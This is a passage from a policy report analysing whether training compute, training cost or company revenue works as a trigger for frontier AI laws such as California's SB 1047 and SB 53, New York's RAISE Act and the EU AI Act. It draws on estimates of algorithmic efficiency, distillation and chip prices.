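Training compute also tracks capability more closely when the training method stays the same. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, the length of tasks a model could complete rose almost in a straight line with compute. The relationship is weaker across developers and years. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science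 questions, rose about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, but that newer models outscored older ones trained with the same amount.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Eight points on this index is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
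| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

These eight models are not a random sample, and Epoch AI rates its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. But estimation error probably can't explain contrasts this large. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is below both thresholds, yet it scores about the same as Grok 4, which is above both and used about 86 times as much compute. All eight models now score well below the leaders. The top score in September 2026 was 166, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

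### From capability to risk

A model's general score is a fair guide to most of its specific skills. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between its index and the individual tests, partly because it builds the index from those tests. The lowest was 0.46. Rankings can also differ by field. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index in September, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat it on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A regulator worried about cyberattacks might care more about the software engineering ranking.

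Risk also depends on who can use a model and under what controls. Moonshot lets anyone download the weights of Kimi K2.5, while xAI gives access to Grok 4 through an online service. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that people who hold a model's weights can train away its built-in safeguards. A compute trigger covers Grok 4, whose use xAI can still monitor and restrict, but exempts Kimi K2.5, which has nearly the same score and which nobody can recall.

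### Better algorithms and better data

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute. If the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C(0) / r^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year (r = 3), a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, two years later. A developer could then use a ninth of the compute that triggers the US threshold to build a model the threshold was meant to cover.

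| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |

Threefold a year is toward the cautious end of the published estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. The shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured works out at a little over threefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

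Some recent estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year once all training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about AI risk, estimates about sixtyfold by averaging the trends at different levels of ability with subjective weights.

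The estimates vary so much because the data are poor. Developers often keep their compute secret, and models reach the top score on most tests before researchers can follow a trend for long. Ho's earlier work assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any one time. He now accepts a critic's point that relaxing this assumption might make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

Small developers may also gain less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help more at larger scales. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in training runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, models far below a threshold improve more slowly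 than the headline rates imply. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, one hundred-millionth of the US threshold, and Mertens and colleagues found rapid gains among small models. The least compute any major developer used to reach a fixed, fairly low exam score fell 50-fold in just over two years.

DeepSeek's models are a recent example of training compute failing to track capability. DeepSeek-V3.2 used only 20% more compute than DeepSeek-R1, released less than eleven months earlier, and scored almost seven points higher.

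How a legislature should adjust a compute threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If the aim is to cover models that reach a dangerous level of ability, the threshold must fall as training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for this and warns that compute rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. If the aim is to cover only the leading developers, the threshold must rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which grows about fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, the ratio between the two thresholds grows 15-fold each year.

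A fixed compute threshold becomes a less reliable guide to capability over time. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that if California leaves SB 53's threshold at 10^26 operations, the law will miss efficient new models while still covering older, inefficient ones that are no more powerful.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else has already used. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the results of training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, and the distilled models scored 62.1% (32 billion parameters), 49.1% (7 billion) and 33.8% (1.5 billion).

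Distilling R1 into another model barely raises that model's compute count. Around 4 billion tokens can be enough. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the original Qwen model, so distillation would add about 0.02%. The European Commission's guidelines leave the compute used to train R1 itself out of the count.

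OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, released in August 2025, is a more recent case. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the larger models OpenAI distilled them from. Yet people comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time. Companies can also distill their competitors' models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs.

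Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The reduction can be far greater for a narrow skill. Distilling R1 cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score on a mathematics test by multiple orders of magnitude. This exception is serious for laws about catastrophic misuse, because an attacker may need only one narrow skill.

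Distillation mostly helps developers catch up, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. Leading companies can also limit it by keeping their best models private or selling access only to selected customers. A threshold that covers the original model therefore covers the source of the ability, but it doesn't cover the models distilled from it.

### Reasoning and inference compute

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Part of their advantage comes from reinforcement learning, which the EU and California both count as training. Reinforcement learning has recently added more capability per operation than pre-training. The rest of their advantage comes from inference, which neither counts.

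Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses rough figures to illustrate how new reasoning methods reduce the pre-training needed for a given level of performance. If OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on the later stages, the new methods could achieve the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million on the later stages. For GPT-5, OpenAI focused on applying these methods to a smaller model, partly because of competitive pressure to release a model soon.

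Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took more than the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP and that training GPT-5, the better model, took less. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer under SB 53 because it has trained one model above the threshold. A duty that applied only to models above the threshold would not cover GPT-5.

A model's capability also depends on how much compute it uses at inference. Suppose a model has 50 billion active parameters and performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. A 1,000-token answer takes about 10^14 operations. If the model first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it uses about 10^16, a hundred times as much, and may solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute is the same in both cases. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measured result, that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in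 a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in one that can reason longer or make many attempts.

Legislators can't fix this by adding inference compute to the training total. Most inference happens after release, often on computers the developer doesn't control. The amount also rises with the number of customers, so counting it would partly measure popularity. The most relevant quantity might be the compute that a determined user could devote to one harmful task, which no developer can find in its own records.

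The cost of long reasoning limits who can use it, but only temporarily. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* notes that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that, for open-weight models (those anyone can download), better algorithms alone cut the price of a given GPQA Diamond score by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

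### Specialized models

A model can be dangerous in one field and poor at everything else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that its own definition of frontier AI, which depends on general test scores, could miss such a model. It suggests that a law could use several triggers, one for general ability and others for specific risks, and cover any system that meets at least one.

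Biology is the obvious case, because a leading model there can fall far below the US compute threshold. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9 trillion DNA letters. If each letter counts as a token, the usual formula gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the threshold. This comparison doesn't show that Evo 2 is dangerous. Small teams can also do serious work in the field. According to Epoch AI, a group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release.

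Lowering the general compute threshold might not help, because these laws cover only general-purpose models. A model that reads and writes only DNA would probably fall outside the US and EU definitions, however much compute its developer used. The separate threshold of 10^23 operations in President Biden's revoked order would have covered a DNA model like Evo 2.

### Does the frontier still need the most compute?

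Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, has made one of the best-known cases against compute thresholds. In Ansari's summary, she calls them shortsighted because they don't count improvements at inference and depend on a stable relationship between training compute and capability that the evidence doesn't support. She also argues that risk does not always rise with compute. The comparison of Kimi K2.5 with Grok 4 supports her on both capability and risk.

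*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how, before reasoning models, developers made progress by pre-training ever larger models on ever more data. This suited regulators, since only a few companies could afford the chips and officials could roughly predict what a larger training run would produce. Caputo argues that pre-training may be running into limits, especially in the supply of good text. If progress continues by other means, more companies will be able to build advanced models in more varied ways, and laws based on scale will lose their effect just as new risks appear.

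Caputo has proved more accurate about capability than about compute. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But pre-training had not stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to project how well GPT-4.5 should perform with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and found that it matched or exceeded the projection. Developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Caputo also worried that the AI Act might not count the training behind reasoning models, but the Commission has addressed this by including reinforcement learning in its guidelines.

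Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the best models still need the most compute. The best statistical evidence for this comes from Mertens and colleagues, but it ends in March 2025 and depends heavily on GPT-4.5. Five months later, GPT-5 outperformed that model with what Epoch AI estimates was about a sixth of the compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pre-training than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Epoch AI also found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That would put them below about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the US threshold.

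The reply is more convincing when applied to companies. Epoch AI concludes that total compute, including compute for experiments, is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. OpenAI's estimated spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though its flagship's final training run shrank. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States, and the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

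Another defense is Heim and Koessler's idea that compute can serve as a first filter. The trigger only needs to identify frontier models, and tests can then determine which of them are dangerous. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from autumn 2024, argues that without such a filter governments would have to require expensive tests of thousands of harmless models, which would ruin many start-ups. This argument assumes that new dangers will appear first in the models trained with the most compute, which was a safer assumption in 2024 than it is now.

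A compute filter can still work if it identifies the right companies, even if it misses some of their models. The US definitions of a frontier developer help because one large training run brings the company into scope. They do less to cover companies close behind the leaders. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the leading closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If a dangerous ability appears first at a covered company, an uncovered one may release a downloadable model with a similar ability only a few months later.

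### Innocent drift and deliberate avoidance

A developer can fall below a compute threshold for reasons unrelated to the threshold itself. US export controls have limited Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022, and Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes a researcher saying that the laboratories "talk about it all the time." Smaller models are also cheaper to run.

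Deliberate avoidance means choosing how to build or report a model in order to escape the law. A developer can reuse capability that other training has already produced, move work to a stage that the law doesn't count, or report the work misleadingly. The first two are also ordinary engineering methods, so an official who looks only at the finished model may not be able to tell why the developer used them. They also weaken Heim and Koessler's argument that staying under a compute threshold lowers the risk, because a developer that changes its method can keep most of the capability.

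Legislators have tried to close these routes in several ways. One is to count compute cumulatively, which the EU does more broadly than California. New York's original RAISE Act had a clause on distilled models. According to Transformer, versions of California's vetoed SB 1047 went further and covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Transformer admits that this is "a bit of a fudge", since someone must decide what counts as similar. The EU can also designate capable models below 10^25 FLOP, but this requires the same kind of judgement.

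*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the jurisdictions it examined has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has got around a compute threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or training spread across several sites.

If developers were stopping just below a threshold, there should be a cluster of models slightly under it and few slightly above. Public estimates don't clearly show this pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b all fall between about 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, around half the EU threshold. A developer trying to use as much compute as it could without crossing the threshold would probably get closer, and chip shortages could explain why the Chinese companies didn't use more. Avoidance is still possible, because many leading closed models have no public estimate and a developer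 worried about measurement error might leave a wide margin.

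## Training cost as a trigger

A model's training cost is the price of the computing power used to train it. A company's development spending is broader, covering research, experiments and training across all its models. A company could spend $2 billion a year on AI without training any single model that cost $100 million. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the original version of New York's RAISE Act both included a training-cost test alongside a compute threshold.

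### How the two bills defined cost

SB 1047 covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer had to calculate that cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, according to the bill's text in the AGORA archive, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Developers that owned their chips also had to use the cloud price, so two companies doing the same training at the same time would arrive at roughly the same cost. Because the calculation used prices at the start of training, a developer could do it before committing to the run.

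SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, so the cost test could only exempt models. An earlier draft covered models that either passed 10^26 operations or had similar capability. The blogger Zvi wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the switch to the $100 million condition "severely weakens" the bill.

The cost condition helped supporters answer critics who feared for start-ups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the June 2024 draft, stressed that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million and that only the legislature could change that figure. A state agency could, however, reset the compute threshold from 2027. The committee noted that legislators might have to pass another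 law if a training run of 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous.

New York's legislature used the same pair of numbers in the bill it passed in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run alone, at average published US cloud prices. It also counted a smaller model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the smaller model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. The duties applied to "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models.

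The distillation clause mattered mostly for companies that distilled their own large models. A start-up that spent $8 million distilling another company's frontier model would not have been a large developer, because its total training cost would have been far below the $100 million threshold.

### Why New York dropped the cost tests

In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with text almost identical to California's SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won back some provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, but not the cost tests. The amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and adopted California's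 tests.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that lobbyists had argued for uniform state laws so that companies would know what to expect. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), Hochul complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". None of these is an objection to measuring cost. New York seems to have dropped the cost tests because California's law didn't have them, not because anyone had shown they would fail.

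One argument for keeping the cost thresholds was that many AI developers raise millions or billions in venture capital while earning little or nothing, and that Chinese developers tend to have lower revenue, as City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) explained. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Skadden, also attributes the legislature's choice of compute cost to developers' lack of revenue. This argument concerns which companies should count as large. Separately, dropping the $100 million floor from the definition of a frontier model made that definition slightly broader, so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations for $80 million now qualifies.

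### Converting operations into dollars

Given an estimate of a model's training compute, the cost at cloud prices is

cost = FLOP × hourly chip price / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

The denominator is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour. For an Nvidia H100 at 40% utilization, that is (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.42 × 10^18. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an H100 price of $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, based on an index of actual rentals. At that price the run costs about $192 million.

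The cost rises in proportion to the price and falls as utilization improves. The table gives the cost of 10^26 operations on H100s.

| Price per chip-hour | 30% utilization | 40% utilization | 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.37 (half the October rental price) | $128 million | $96 million | $77 million |
| $2.74 (October rental price) | $257 million | $192 million | $154 million |
| $3.53 (October advertised price) | $330 million | $248 million | $198 million |

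At either October price, SB 1047's $100 million threshold would exempt no training run above 10^26 operations, because every such run on H100s costs well over that amount. If the price halved, a run at 40% utilization would fall just below the threshold, but the same model trained at 30% utilization would still be covered. A developer could therefore escape the law by raising utilization, which would not make the model any safer.

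The other dollar figures match compute thresholds less well. At the October rental price, the 3 × 10^25 operations in SB 1047's fine-tuning rule cost about $58 million, so the rule's $10 million test would have had no effect until prices fell by more than four-fifths. New York's $5 million floor for distilled models had no accompanying compute threshold, but at the same price it corresponds to about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model, the earlier example, would cost around $1,500, so the floor would miss distillation of that kind.

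"Average market price" is also imprecise. The $3.53 figure is the median of 36 rates advertised by 34 providers, while the rental index that same week was $2.74. New York's reference to "published" prices suggests advertised rates, but SB 1047's wording could mean either. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100 prices in July ranging from $1.38 an hour at small providers to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies. The same run would cost $97 million at the lowest price and $863 million at the highest. Both bills left the calculation to the developer, provided it was reasonable. Neither named a chip, so a developer could presumably use the price of a newer one that does more operations per dollar.

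Prices can also change quickly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips in late 2026. Under a cost test, two identical models could have different legal duties because their developers started training a few months apart.

### What happens as computing gets cheaper

A threshold fixed in dollars lets a developer use more computing power each year without crossing it. Epoch AI estimates that chips' performance per dollar grows by 49% a year. The figures below assume that rental prices follow that trend from October's level, which they may not do in any given year.

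| Years from October 2026 | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Compute that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $192 million | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | $129 million | 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 | $87 million | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 3 | $58 million | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 5 | $26 million | 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP |

After about 20 months, $100 million would buy 10^26 operations. From then on, coverage under SB 1047 would depend on the dollar test. By the fifth year, a developer could train a model with almost four times the compute threshold and still be exempt. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, with no cost test, would cover that model.

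SB 1047 would have made the drift slightly worse, because it would have raised the dollar threshold each year with California's consumer prices. At 3% inflation, the threshold would reach $116 million after five years, and a developer could use 4.4 × 10^26 operations before reaching it. Legislators could cancel the drift by tying the threshold to the price of computing instead, but it would then always correspond to the same number of operations, making it equivalent to a FLOP threshold.

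Under a dollar line, cheaper chips compound the gains from better algorithms. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a developer just under a fixed FLOP line can do the equivalent of three times as much training each year as the year before, while one just under a fixed dollar line can do about 4.5 times as much. This faster growth may suit a law aimed only at the leading developers, but it makes a dollar line even worse than a FLOP line at catching models with a particular level of ability.

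### Deciding what counts as a cost

The formula covers the cost of one training run, which can be a poor guide to the cost of building a model. DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million, and the figure was soon widely cited as the price of a near-frontier model.

DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million for V3 is plausible as the price of a single run. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a closely related model, took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $6.7 million at October's rental price and 40% utilization. But *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that DeepSeek improved V3 by distilling from R1 and left the cost of training R1 out of the total. DeepSeek did not publish R1's development costs, so outsiders can't tell how far the true figure exceeded $6 million.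 New York's original definition counted only the final run, so the smaller figure would have been the relevant one.

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles to prevent this kind of accounting. The first is to count everything a developer spends on the technical work of a project, including failed runs, discarded versions, data preparation and the training of any "teacher" model used for distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had recommended leaving out discarded versions. Casper and colleagues object that this would give developers a reason to move work into whatever category the law excluded.

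Two of the principles are exemptions. Developers would not count open models or data they got free from others, partly because the original cost is often impossible to find out. Regulators could still count anything the same developer had released in, say, the previous six months, to stop a company from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as free. Developers could also leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data or testing for national security dangers. Otherwise a company near the threshold would have a reason to do less safety work. But much safety work also makes a model more useful, so the developer would have to justify each exemption in a form an auditor could check.

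| Item | New York's original "compute cost" | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Counted | Counted |
| Failed runs and discarded versions | Not counted | Counted |
| Experiments | Not counted | Counted if part of the project; basic research is a gray area |
| Developer's own teacher model | Not counted | Counted |
| Purchased data | Not counted | Counted |
| Staff | Not counted | Not counted |
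| Chips the developer owns | Their use in the final run, at cloud prices | Their use, but not their purchase |
| Free models and data from others | Not counted | Not counted |
| Work that only reduces risk | Counted if part of the final run | Not counted |

Casper and colleagues exclude labor from the cost of a project, which leaves a gap in how data is counted. A contractor's bill for writing training examples is a project cost, but if the developer's own employees write them, the expense looks like excluded labor. SB 1047's June 2024 draft had a similar exclusion in its penalties, capping the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of developing the model "excluding labor". The draft therefore used one measure of cost to decide who was covered and another to set the maximum fine.

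Under two further principles, developers could use reasonable estimates where exact records don't exist, as accountants do when they value assets, but would have to file an itemized report explaining their estimates and exemptions. Cost has an advantage over compute here, because a developer that pays to query another company's model has an invoice but may not know how many operations the answers took.

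Casper and colleagues would also make cost and compute separate triggers, so that crossing either one is enough. Human-written data is expensive and takes no computing, while machine-generated data is cheap and takes a lot, so a developer could shift between them to stay under a single threshold. In the earlier example of 20,000 H100s running for 90 days, the run costs $118 million at October's rental price but uses only 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 1047 would have exempted this run because it required crossing both thresholds, but a law that required crossing only one would cover it.

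But changing "and" to "or" would not have given either state two independent tests. Both bills calculated cost by pricing the training compute, so an "or" would only have lowered the compute threshold to the amount $100 million could buy. A cost trigger adds a separate test only if it counts other expenses, such as data. The last principle is to update thresholds and accounting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months. For its dollar threshold, SB 1047 provided only for inflation adjustments.

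Counting the cost of a whole project also requires deciding where the project ends. Suppose a company trains three models, with final runs costing $60 million, $20 million and $20 million, and spends another $150 million on experiments that help all three. If it divides the cost of the experiments equally, the largest model costs $110 million and crosses a $100 million threshold. If it assigns $35 million to the largest model and $57.5 million to each of the others, the largest costs $95 million, the others cost $77.5 million each, and no model crosses. An itemized report would show how the company divided the money, but an auditor might struggle to prove that the division was wrong. A threshold on the company's total spending would avoid the need to divide shared costs.

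## Company revenue as a trigger

A revenue test applies to the whole company, so nobody has to divide shared costs between models. California's SB 53 defines a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

SB 53 uses gross revenue, which is income before expenses, so a company that takes in $600 million and loses $2 billion still counts as large. The test includes all sales, from AI subscriptions to groceries, and the threshold does not adjust for inflation. A company's revenue in 2026 determines its status for all of 2027.

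### What depends on the test

Every frontier developer has some duties under SB 53, but the more demanding ones apply only to large frontier developers.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Publish a short report on its basic features and intended uses | Also summarize risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
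| Models used inside the company | No regular reports | Send the state summaries of any risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Also make none about following the framework |
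| Whistleblowers | Do not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers | Also provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None in SB 53's penalty clause | Up to $1 million per violation |

A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident violates SB 53, but the law's penalty clause covers only large developers. Employees can still sue over retaliation. The revenue test therefore affects both how much a developer must do and whether the state can fine it under SB 53 for failing to do it.

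### From $100 million to $500 million

In early July 2025, SB 53 had no revenue test and covered anyone who had trained a model above the compute threshold. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, agreed to add a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. Anthropic had used the same figure in a transparency proposal published nine days before the hearing.

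The committee presented the revenue test as a response to Bommasani and colleagues, who criticized training compute as an imperfect way to decide whom to regulate. This was an odd response, because the same researchers also warned against generic measures of company size. A revenue test reduces the number of companies covered but doesn't make the law better at identifying dangerous models.

The threshold was $500 million by 2 September, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended that day. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped the independent audits that were to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Adam Billen of Encode,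 an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. The $500 million figure therefore seems to have come from bargaining rather than from an estimate of compliance costs.

The September changes also extended the bill's basic duties to frontier developers below the revenue threshold, which would have had no duties under the July amendments. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue therefore had more duties under the final bill than under the July version, while one with $300 million had far fewer.

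At the hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener defended the two levels by saying that he did not want to put the same obligations on start-ups as on "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI", because start-ups have fewer resources. Assemblymember Diane Dixon worried that "nefarious actors" might earn less than $500 million and stay "under the radar". Wiener replied that few laboratories could afford to train such large models, and that people who ignore the law are a problem for any law. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1. The Assembly passed it 45 to 7 the next day, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

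Some business groups objected to the revenue test even though it exempted some companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wrote that the law should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. The principle is sound, but DeepSeek is a poor example because its R1 and V3.2 models are far below the compute threshold. The law would exclude them whatever the company earned.

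### The case for a revenue test

The argument for a revenue trigger is that compliance has fixed costs, which are harder for small companies to bear. A company with one model needs a safety framework, risk assessments and people to maintain them, much as a company with ten models does. If this costs $3 million a year, it takes 0.6% of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales, but 30% at a company with $10 million. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post that criticizes the revenue threshold, concedes that exempting smaller firms could keep the law from protecting established companies against new competitors.

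The next premise, that companies with more revenue can better afford these costs, is generally true, but revenue is a poor guide to what a frontier developer can afford. A start-up that can pay about $192 million for a training run of 10^26 operations can presumably pay another $3 million, even if it has no customers. The bill's supporters described the covered developers as companies "spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars" on training.

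This objection will weaken as computing gets cheaper. If the same run costs only $26 million in five years, $3 million a year will be a serious added expense. By then, many small companies may be above a fixed compute threshold, and a financial test would do more to protect them.

The remaining premise is that revenue is easy to establish. Companies already record it for tax authorities and investors, and accountants often audit it. Training compute has no comparable system of independent checks. Courts and regulators are also familiar with revenue as a concept. California's consumer privacy law has a revenue threshold, originally $25 million, and the state's 2023 law on climate-related financial risk, SB 261, uses $500 million.

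Outsiders can't always look up a developer's revenue, because private companies don't have to publish their accounts. SB 53 also doesn't define "gross revenues". Suppose a cloud company sells $600 million of access to a developer's model and keeps 20%. The developer's revenue is $600 million if accounting rules treat it as the seller, but $480 million, which is below the threshold, if they treat the cloud company as the seller. A developer might therefore be able to change its legal status by rewriting the contract, without changing the model.

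None of these premises concerns danger. As *More on SB 53* puts it, a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". Wiener's defense was about fairness, which a revenue test serves reasonably well. But exempting companies with low sales leaves a safety gap, and its size depends on how many dangerous models those companies produce.

### A year is a long time

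Using the previous calendar year's revenue keeps a company's status stable for twelve months, but a fast-growing developer can be well above the threshold long before the heavier duties begin. A company whose 2027 revenue passes $500 million in February does not count as large until January 2028.

Anthropic's growth shows how much this can matter. The company has said that its annualized revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the figure a year earlier at about $100 million. If revenue grew at a steady rate between those two points, the total for 2024, in billions of dollars, was

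0.1 × (10 − 1) / ln 10 ≈ 0.39

or about $390 million. Had SB 53 been in force in 2025, Anthropic would then have stayed below the $500 million threshold for the whole year. That May it released Claude Opus 4, which may have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. By August its annualized revenue was over $5 billion.

The original $100 million threshold would have covered Anthropic in 2025. Raising the threshold to $500 million delays the heavier duties by a year for a company whose revenue grows fivefold each year, and by almost nine years for one whose revenue grows 20% a year.

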